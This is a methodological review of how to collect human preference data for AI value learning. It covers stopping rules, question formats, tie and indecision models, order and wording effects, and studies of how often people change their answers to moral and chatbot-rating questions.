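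An ordinary significance test is not a safe way to decide when to stop a survey. Suppose people are evenly split between two rules and the hospital tests for a difference after every 100 answers, up to 500. If it stops at the first result significant at the 5 per cent level, it will declare a winner about 14 per cent of the time. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's probabilities do not have this problem, because they come from a Bayesian analysis in which the choice of questions depends only on answers already in the data. They still depend on the model and its starting assumptions. If the model is wrong, the calculated uncertainty can be small enough to end the survey while the estimate is still poor, as in Mindermann and colleagues' test with interacting features.

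### Keeping some questions random

Developers can guard against this by choosing some questions at random throughout the survey and using those answers to check the model before fitting it to them. Actively chosen questions are a poor test of the model because they are not typical of the choices the system will face. Keswani and colleagues also note that data from active selection are tied to the model that chose them and may not suit another. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), two language models performed very differently when trained on the same selected data.

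If the hospital sets aside 200 of its 1,200 comparisons and the model predicts 70 per cent of them correctly, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure of the model but not a slight one. Developers who spread the random questions over the whole survey can also check whether the model predicts early answers worse than late ones, which could mean that people changed their minds as they answered.

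How many questions to set aside for checking the model is a matter of judgement. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulations, a tournament that used random pairs for half its comparisons did worse than the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs alone. But they used the random answers to set initial scores, not to check the model, so the result doesn't show how large a check should be.

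## How the form of the question changes the answers

In nearly all the questions so far, respondents chose one of two options. The hospital could also ask them to pick the best of its four objectives, rank all four, rate each separately, or say how much better one is than another. These formats differ in how much information an answer can give, how much work answering takes, and what the scores mean. The same people can also appear to want different things depending on the format.

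### Six formats

An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. Real answers carry less, because respondents are inconsistent and some answers are easy to predict.

| Format | Question | Possible answers | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 |
| Best of several | Which of these four is best? | 4 | 2 |
| Full ranking | What is your order for these four? | 24 | 4.6 |
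| Rating | How good is this one, from 1 to 5? | 5 | 2.3 |
| Strength of preference | Which is better, and by a little or a lot? (ties allowed) | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ratio | How many times better is this one than that one? | No fixed number | No fixed limit |

Forced choices are the easiest format for respondents, who only have to keep two options in mind. Each choice provides little information, which Bıyık (2022) calls an important limitation in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Scores estimated from these choices give the order of the options and, if the model is right, the distances between them, but they have no zero point.

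To pick the best of four options, respondents must read four descriptions, and the answer doesn't show how they would order the other three. A single pick may be enough for a hospital that only wants to know the top option. Asking for the worst option as well takes little extra effort and provides much more information. With five options, naming the best and the worst settles seven of the ten pairs. A full ranking settles all ten, but respondents must also order the middle options, where they may have no preference.

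Ratings can show how much people like an option, which comparisons don't show. If the winning rule averages 2 out of 5, the hospital knows that people dislike even the winner. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s in each expert's ratings ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Not all the experts rated the same paintings, but differences that large probably reflect how the experts use the scale as well as what they think of the paintings.

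Asking people how strongly they prefer an option shows how far apart the two options are for them, as well as which one they prefer. Bıyık studies a format where people move a slider between two options. If answers contained no error, a plain choice would only show which side of a boundary a person's weights lie on, while a slider position short of either end would give an exact equation for them. In practice, one person may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better", so the analyst has to estimate or assume where each category begins.

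Ratio answers are the most ambitious because they state how many times as good one objective is as another. Three ratios can place all four objectives on one scale, and extra ratios can be used to check consistency. Someone who calls life-years twice as good as longest wait, and longest wait three times as good as a lottery, should call life-years six times as good as a lottery. But a ratio needs a true zero, so "three times as good as a lottery" has no clear meaning to someone who thinks a lottery does harm. Odds from a Bradley–Terry model are a different kind of ratio. Odds of 1.49 to 1 mean that people choose life-years 1.49 times as often as longest wait, not that they think it 1.49 times as good.

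### Why one ranking is not six answers

When developers split a ranking of four objectives into pairs, they get six results. Six separate choices could produce 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only 24 match a ranking, because the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a respondent ranks life-years above longest wait and longest wait above the lottery, the result for life-years against the lottery adds no information. Results that share an option are also usually correlated. If all four objectives are equally popular, life-years beats both longest wait and worst off in a third of rankings, whereas two independent comparisons would both favour it only a quarter of the time.

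Suppose that 100 people rank the four objectives and are split almost evenly on every pair. Splitting each ranking into its six pairs gives 600 results, and software that treats these as independent will report a standard error of 0.14 for each score difference. The correct figure is 0.18. Each ranking gives about as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, or 3.8 if the developers fit a model of the whole ranking. By the same calculation, picking the best of four is equivalent to 1.5 comparisons. A ranking therefore saves time only if respondents can produce it faster than about four comparisons.

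### Whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings

Researchers often say that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they judge each one alone. Three experiments tested this by having people judge the same material both ways.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 items from an Anthropic data set, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with a conversation and two possible AI responses. Thirty-three annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored the responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two in each item. Two people judged each item. Zhao and colleagues had their experts rate 150 paintings on five aspects, then compare pairs of the same paintings. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song,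 Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or said which of two was better.

The table shows how well people agreed about which option was better. All the measures correct for chance, so 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

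| Experiment | Judged separately | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Comparisons do better than ratings in every row, but usually by very little. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement on the numbers themselves, it was higher for ratings (0.48) than for preferences with a strength attached (0.43). They found no evidence that preference data are higher quality. Comparisons have the clearest advantage in the painting experiment, but those experts compared the paintings two days after rating them all, so familiarity may have helped. Comparing took 108 hours in total and rating took 7, mainly because there were 12 times as many pairs as paintings.

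Song and colleagues saw their largest improvement, from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German, when translators saw two translations together and still marked the errors in each. This suggests that seeing the options side by side matters more than choosing between them. The hospital could try showing all four objectives on one screen and asking for a rating of each.

High agreement can also come from easy questions. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed on 95 per cent of comparisons, which the paper attributes partly to large differences in quality between the items. Agreement is a doubtful measure of how good a values survey is, because people who want different things ought to disagree however the question is asked.

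More seriously, the two formats may not measure the same thing. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a person's own scores and choices matched on only 60 per cent of items, about as often as two different people's choices did (59 per cent). After correction for chance, agreement was somewhat higher within a person (0.50) than between people (0.40). Nobody answered twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

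*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an even weaker match. For 500 pairs of AI responses, ratings from 1 to 7 agreed with direct choices only 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the two sets of answers had the same totals but were unrelated. Most of the mismatches were ties in one format but not the other. The formats favoured opposite responses in 14 per cent of pairs, which is a third of the pairs where neither format gave a tie. In one case, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

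The question format can change which system looks better. When people judged by direct choice, a system trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings improved by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the choice-trained system improved by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained one by 5. An AI model supplied the training answers, but the result is still a reason to check value scores with a format other than the one that produced them.

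### What a tie means

Many surveys let respondents answer "equally good". The usual way to include these answers is the Davidson model, which Zhao and colleagues fitted to their experts' comparisons. If d is the difference between two value scores, it gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 0.5, life-years against longest wait gives 48 per cent for life-years, 32 per cent for longest wait and 20 per cent ties. For life-years against the lottery, where the gap is wider, ties fall to 17 per cent. The model assumes that people call a tie because two options are close in value.

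In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin for 30 per cent of its answers. In the second group, 83 per cent of answers favoured the more popular patient. The first group's figure was 89 per cent if the researchers dropped the coin flips and 77 per cent if they counted each one as half a vote for each patient, so neither method matched the forced answers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have favoured the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose, a weaker leaning than everyone else's. The researchers' significance test treated votes as independent, but each person cast 15,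 so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Offering a coin flip as an answer matters most when two patients are nearly identical. If one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four, people who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A survey that forces a choice would therefore show a wide gap between two patients whom most people would treat alike.

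In a second survey of 40 questions, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision to each person's answers. No single explanation fitted everyone. Some people seemed to flip a coin when the patients were similar, and others when both seemed deserving.

### A person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a theory of where indecision comes from. They model a person who has several priorities that may pull in different directions. Their model turns these priorities into an answer in four steps:

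1. Each priority ranks complete decision rules, not single cases, and has a weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. For a choice between patients A and B, the person considers how much each priority would gain if the rule picked A instead of B while its decisions in all other cases stayed fixed. The person repeats this for every way the rule might behave elsewhere and combines the results, for example by averaging.
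3. The weighted gains on A's side add up to a score s<sub>A</sub>, and those on B's side to s<sub>B</sub>.
4. If s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub> is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but |s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>| is small compared with it, the person is conflicted. Otherwise the person prefers the side with the higher score.

Suppose a respondent cares equally about life-years and waiting time. Patient A would gain many more years, and patient B has waited much longer, so s<sub>A</sub> is 0.40 and s<sub>B</sub> is 0.35. With both thresholds at 0.25, the respondent is conflicted, because the total of 0.75 is above 0.25 but the difference of 0.05 is less than a quarter of the total. For two very similar patients, the scores might be 0.05 and 0.04, and the respondent is indifferent because the total is below 0.25. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the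 difference between the scores, so it treats both questions as near-ties. Flanigan and Si prove that the standard models are the special case in which both thresholds are zero and no priority depends on what happens in other cases.

Some priorities do depend on other cases. Suppose the hospital has two treatments to allocate between two districts, and a respondent wants each district to get one. When asked whether the first should go to North, the respondent would want that only if the second goes to South. Averaged over both places the second could go, the wish for equality favours neither district, so it doesn't affect the answer. The paper proves that no number of such questions can reveal how much weight a priority of this kind has. If the respondent cares overwhelmingly about equality and very slightly about relatives in North, the developers will see only the preference for North and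 send both treatments there, which is close to the worst outcome by the respondent's own values.

Proportionality has the same problem. A respondent who thinks North should get slightly more than half of all treatments may favour North in every case, and the fitted rule will give North every treatment. Equal treatment requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in, say, the patient's ethnicity, but a single comparison shows only one of those cases.

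This argument assumes that respondents give equal weight to everything the rule might do in other cases. Someone who believes the hospital already neglects South might choose South every time, and the developers would mistake that concern about fairness for a preference for the district. The argument also applies only to questions about single cases. Respondents can express a view about proportionality when they compare whole rules, or policies described by overall fairness figures, as in Johnston and colleagues' survey. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities first and using these to interpret their comparisons.

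### What an opt-out saves and what it loses

People struggle with these questions. Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or changing their minds. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Reports of indecision can also be informative. A choice shows only which side has more support, whereas a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which narrows down the weights much further. Flanigan and Si measured the benefit in simulations with five priorities and actively chosen questions. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights, which can be at most 2. These results are for thresholds of 0.4:

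| Method | Error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
| Indecision allowed, but those answers discarded | 0.34 |
| Indecision allowed and used | 0.014 |

The method that used indecision needed only about 25 questions to bring the error below 0.05. Letting respondents distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so one "can't decide" button is enough. At the highest thresholds, where indecision was most common, perfectly modelled forced choices did better.

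The simulations favour the opt-out, because the simulated people report indecision by the same kind of rule that the learner assumes. The paper acknowledges the main objection, that real people may opt out to avoid the effort of deciding. Like tie votes, discarded opt-outs raise the number of respondents needed. If 30 per cent opt out, as in the kidney survey, the hospital needs about 385 people to get the 270 choices needed to detect a 60–40 split. Discarding is common in AI training. The usual method of training a reward model on choices cannot use "equal" answers, which made up 31 per cent of direct comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' human data.

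Forcing people to choose also has drawbacks. Flanigan and Si simulated undecided people who chose at random, followed their top priority or favoured whoever was most like themselves. The learned rule lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available value on average, but between 17 and 39 per cent in the worst case. A sensible compromise is to offer the opt-out, then ask those who use it which option they would choose if they had to. The hospital keeps both answers, and people no longer save effort by opting out.

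### Order, wording and fatigue

Respondents may favour whichever option they see first. Suppose being first adds 0.2 to an option's log-odds. If everyone sees "longest wait" before "worst off", a true tie will come out as 55–45, the same split that the running example assumes is real. In Zhao and colleagues' data, individual experts chose the first painting in 53 to 70 per cent of comparisons. The experts may have favoured the first position, or the better painting may have come first more often.

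Swapping the sides for a random half of respondents separates these explanations and largely cancels the bias. The hospital can then count how often people choose the first option across all six pairs. With 1,200 answers, it has more than 90 per cent power to detect a 55 per cent share for the first option. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared their annotators' preferences with the scores they gave when rating responses separately. The annotators preferred the first response more often, by 43 to 37 per cent, but also scored it higher, so the difference probably reflected quality. Bansal and colleagues showed their AI annotator each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed. This removes the bias but makes a position effect look like indifference.

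Wording can change answers as well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the question people answered when comparing examples of behaviour shifted their choices towards whichever of three preference models the researchers had targeted. One model assumes that people judge each example by the reward collected, and another by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. The paper presents this as a way to make answers easier for an algorithm to interpret, but in a values survey it means that a model may fit well only because the question led people to answer that way. The hospital can randomly assign two or three wordings of each question and check whether the scores differ. It can also give some respondents a reworded duplicate later in the survey, though a changed answer might then reflect ordinary inconsistency.

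None of these studies measured fatigue directly, but some took precautions against it. Zhao and colleagues required at least ten seconds of viewing per pair, separated the two formats by a two-day rest and repeated 30 pairs for each expert. With 30 repeats, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, which is too large to show whether one person is getting tired, so the developers would have to pool repeats from many people. McElfresh and colleagues used attention checks in their 40-question survey and excluded 18 of 150 people for failing them.

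Flanigan and Si consider it realistic to ask each person for a few tens of comparisons, but burdensome to ask for hundreds. A pilot study can give a more exact limit if each respondent gets the questions in a random order and the developers estimate the inverse temperature, β, separately for early and late answers. If β has halved by the thirtieth question, each answer from then on carries a quarter of the information, and the hospital would do better to stop there and recruit more people.

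## How often people change their answers

Even a rested respondent may choose life-years over longest wait on Monday and reverse the choice on Thursday. A few research teams have asked the same people the same questions repeatedly, in one case up to 20 times, which gives us some idea of how often this happens.

### Changed answers, cycles and disagreement

A person changes their answer when they respond differently to the same question, so developers can detect this only by repeating the question. In a cycle, one person's answers to different questions fit no ranking, and developers can find this in a single session. Both are different from disagreement, since two people who disagree may each be consistent.

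Inconsistent answers can form a cycle, in which a respondent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a respondent has a definite ranking of three objectives but gives the answer that fits it only 86 per cent of the time, the three answers will form a cycle with probability 0.86 × 0.14, or about 12 per cent. Guessing would produce one 25 per cent of the time. An occasional cycle is therefore weak evidence that someone has no ranking. But random error can't explain why a person gives the same cycle on every occasion, because that person has never changed an answer.

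### Converting between two measures

Researchers measure consistency in two ways, and the figures are easy to mix up. Response stability, s, is the share of a person's answers that match that person's most frequent answer. Repeat agreement is the chance that two answers from the same person match. They match if both are the usual answer, which has probability s², or if both are the other one, which has probability (1 − s)²:

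$$\text{repeat agreement} = s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

With a stability of 86 per cent, repeat agreement is 0.740 + 0.020, or about 76 per cent. This person departs from the usual answer 14 per cent of the time, but two of the person's answers differ 24 per cent of the time. To convert in the other direction, call repeat agreement a:

$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Both formulas assume that the person's leaning stays the same and that each answer is independent of the others.

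Having few repeats also inflates stability, because stability can never fall below 50 per cent. Someone who answers the same question 20 times by tossing a coin will have an average stability of about 59 per cent.

### The same kidney decisions up to 20 times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited each person to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

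In the second study, average stability was about 99 per cent on the three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent on the three contested ones. Stability on the contested pairs varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Depending on the pair, between a quarter and two-fifths of people never changed their answer, while a few answered almost at random. Only 5 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Misplaced clicks probably explain little of this, because a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

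In the first study, the researchers expected three pairs to divide people, but only one did. Stability on that pair was 90 per cent.

These results come from 19 of the 30 recruits and 52 of the 82, because the researchers left out anyone who gave fewer than half of the 600 requested answers. Only 17 of the 30 and 29 of the 82 finished.

The closest pair in the second study split 53–47, and its stability was 86 per cent. Stability would have been about 59 per cent if everyone had shared the same slight leaning, and 100 per cent if everyone had held a fixed view, so the split came more from lasting differences between people than from wavering.

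The averages also give an estimate of the correlation between two answers from the same person, which the design effect depends on. Average repeat agreement on the contested pairs works out at about 80 per cent. This is higher than the 76 per cent for one person with a stability of 86 per cent, because the most consistent people raise the average by more than the least consistent lower it. Agreement of 80 per cent implies a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 assumed earlier in calculating how much repeated answers add.

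Boerstler and colleagues argue that with so much instability, nobody can be sure that the patient with 53 per cent is the group's real choice. That is true, but mainly because the sample is small. Even with all their repeated answers, 52 people give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. When people change their answers, the group's split moves towards 50–50, which correction formulas can partly undo.

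### A larger study, and other kinds of judgement

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They described each patient by eight features and repeated six pairs twice in each session. In the simplest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

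On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so less often when the trade-offs were simple. A person with typical stability who answered the same question twice would therefore give different answers 11 to 32 per cent of the time.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The analysis covers only those who completed at least three. People who keep coming back are probably more careful than those who leave, so the general public may be less consistent than this group. At the same rates, a hospital would need to start with about 350 people for 100 to pass the checks and complete three sessions.

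In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart. The acts came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can sacrifice some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20 per cent of people switched between saying that the agent should and should not act. The kidney study's range was similar, at 6 to 20 per cent, but that study used a different measure. The 8 to 20 per cent is the share of people whose two answers differed, so it implies higher stability.

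In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to each of their own questions, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Ten people judged 75 of their pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called that reply much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the changed answers may have been "about the same" rather than a preference for the other reply.

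The table gives the results on both scales. The converted figures are rough because they treat everyone in a group as having equally stable answers.

| Study | Judgement | Response stability | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Kidney allocation, easy pairs | 99% | 98–99% (converted) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Kidney allocation, contested pairs | 86–88% | 76–79% (converted) |
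| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney allocation, six pairs | 80–94% | 68–89% (converted) |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas | 89–96% (converted) | 80–92% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot replies | 80% (converted) | 68% |

Judgements about facts may be steadier than preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI responses were, then rate some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. The ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Any change is at least one point, so at least two-thirds of the ratings stayed the same.

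None of these studies asked people to choose between the objectives themselves. The kidney pairs are the most similar to that choice, and a hospital should probably expect results like those for the contested pairs.

### Difficulty and response time

People change their answers most when the options are close in value to them, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, then used those weights to calculate how differently that person valued the two patients in a pair. On the contested pairs, the correlation between this difference and stability was 0.43. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern using weights estimated only from pairs they did not repeat.

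The number of features on which the patients differed mattered less. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, all three contested pairs differed on all five features, but so did one easy pair, and its stability was still 99 per cent.

Haste does not seem to be the main cause either. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the closest pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Dropping all answers faster than nine seconds did not raise stability. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers were modestly associated with lower stability.

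People can take a long time to answer because they are being careful or because they are undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two AI responses before choosing between them. Annotators who reread the text were more likely to agree with other annotators, and those who went back and forth between the responses were less likely to. A developer who discards slow answers would therefore lose some of the most careful ones.

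### Whether people's decision rules drift

People might change their answers because of random variation around a fixed rule or because the rule itself changed. To look for changes in the rule, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. Because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly, some mismatch is inevitable, so the researchers also simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated person agreed 89 per cent of the time. The researchers took the gap as evidence that real people change their rules, but real people also make random errors, which would lower agreement even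 if their rules stayed fixed. A fairer baseline would include such errors in the simulation.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of drift. Models of the same person agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. If people only made random errors around a fixed rule, the models should agree equally well whether the sessions were two days or a week apart. So some people's rules probably drift, but not by much over a week or so.

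To see what kind of change this was, the researchers split people at the median on two measures: response stability and agreement between session models. The 147 people who were more stable on both tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were less stable on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each.

A model trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group than for the more stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because people's inconsistency on repeated questions limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Drift also seems to contribute, since models trained on one session usually did worse for the less stable group the further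 ahead they had to predict.

Because people change their answers, a reward model's accuracy can look mediocre even when it is close to people's own consistency. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was tested only on strong preferences and predicted 73 per cent of people's choices. People repeated their own strong preferences only 74 per cent of the time.

### The argument that some answers are not preferences

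The studies so far assume that there is a preference behind the changing answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this. Their argument, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, goes roughly as follows:

1. A person with a genuine preference gives consistent answers when the same question comes at another time, in other words or in another order.
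2. Many annotators do not give consistent answers.
3. Much of the data that developers treat as preferences therefore does not record genuine preferences.

They conclude that developers should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

In 1964 Philip Converse found that survey respondents' answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He called answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Psychologists later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues treat genuineness as a matter of degree. In their scheme, a non-attitude carries no information about a person's values, a constructed preference carries some, and a settled preference the most.

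Their evidence for the second premise comes from two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 683 pairs in which one person had scored replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs, or 20 per cent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of the 136, the replies were different, so a person could reasonably score them differently. The prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same in only 44 cases.

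The researchers judged that 25 of these 44 cases were non-attitudes and 14 were constructed preferences. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the user scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is good evidence that some scores mean nothing. However, all 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or factual questions rather than contested values, which matter most for the researchers' argument. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine but unsettled.

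The second data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they judged equivalent in meaning. On those three pairs, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. These data do concern harm, and they suggest that wording can greatly affect some people's ratings.

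### The 18.6 per cent of labels that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts in PluriHarms. The way they calculated this figure makes it less alarming, though it has attracted attention because it suggests that unreliable annotators decide nearly one label in five.

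The researchers first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variation in the person's ratings within the theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

This ratio does not measure changed answers, because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates a request for safety advice as harmless and a request for dangerous instructions as very harmful has a good reason for varying their ratings within a theme, but will look less consistent than someone who rates everything on the theme as harmful.

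The researchers then drew five annotators at a time and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The two add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. If so, filtering out inconsistent people changed 11 per cent of the labels and meant removing half of the annotators.

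Even that 11 per cent needs to be compared with the result from random halves. Li and colleagues chose many of the prompts because they were borderline, so verdicts from five people would sometimes change whichever half the researchers used.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Some of this difference may come from how consistency was measured, because rating every prompt on a theme as very harmful counts as consistent.

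### Objections to filtering out inconsistent people

A weak preference also produces varied answers. If a respondent chooses life-years over longest wait 60 per cent of the time, two of their answers will match only 52 per cent of the time, even though the preference is real. Coin tosses would match 50 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences, but they want to distinguish these from no preference at all.

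It is hard to tell from repeated questions whether one person is answering at random. Someone who chooses life-years 60 per cent of the time will have an average stability of about 62 per cent when asked the same question 20 times, against 59 per cent for someone who tosses a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator and having repeats make up 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, so each person would have to answer roughly 200 to 400 questions. If true repeat agreement is 76 per cent, 20 repeated items measure it to within about 19 percentage points. A survey about objectives can use a few repeats to estimate consistency for the whole group, but not to decide whose answers to discard.

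Dropping unstable answers would also discard much of the information about trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers are least stable on close decisions, which reveal the most about those trade-offs.

Filtering out inconsistent respondents can also remove a viewpoint. In PluriHarms, dropping the less consistent half would leave annotators who see more harm, and an AI system trained on their ratings would refuse more requests. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who weighed many features were less stable than those who relied on a few. A hospital that kept only its most consistent respondents would favour people with simple rules, such as always choosing the patient with more dependents, over people who weigh many features.

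There is little evidence so far that filtering makes AI systems better, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help. Answers that workers were less confident about were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. This is only indirect evidence, because the study measured agreement between workers and researchers rather than consistency over time.

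Consistent answers are not necessarily valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator would pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developers intended.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tested a gentler alternative to filtering. Annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels, then checked their own explanations and rejected any that no longer seemed valid. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they removed their own errors, and to 0.69 when they could also reject one another's labels. For value questions, only self-correction would be appropriate, because letting annotators reject one another's labels would allow a majority to overrule a minority.

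### Telling a change of mind from noise

People sometimes change an answer for a good reason, such as thinking of something new. Two answers can't show whether this has happened, but a third can help. Suppose a respondent chooses life-years first and longest wait a week later. If they have changed their mind, the third answer should also be longest wait. If they have a fixed leaning but waver, the third answer is equally likely to match either of the first two.

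Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used this test and describe the results in a blog post, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022). Changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third. People were not more confident in their second judgement, and those who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were neither more nor less likely to change their answers. Most of the changes therefore look like noise. The drift in the kidney study suggests that a minority of changes were not noise, although people in that study made many more decisions and so had more chance to develop a view.

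Even a lasting change may not be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the people who came to rely on fewer features. These people may have become tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of what they value. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better evidence. The researchers conclude that developers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

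### Which answer should count

Some people would rather an AI system follow their considered answer than their first one. In a survey about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) asked respondents how desirable it was for an AI to decide as they would "with sufficient time and information". Over a quarter called this essential, and another quarter called it very desirable. Respondents cared about it more when the stakes were high.

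This supports giving people time to think, but it doesn't make the latest answer the right one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences in new situations form through reflection, and proposes that people work out their preferences in a dialogue with a language model. The cited consumer research suggests that such prompting makes stated preferences more stable. But a language model's questions may also steer people towards particular conclusions, and an answer reached this way could be stable without being their own.

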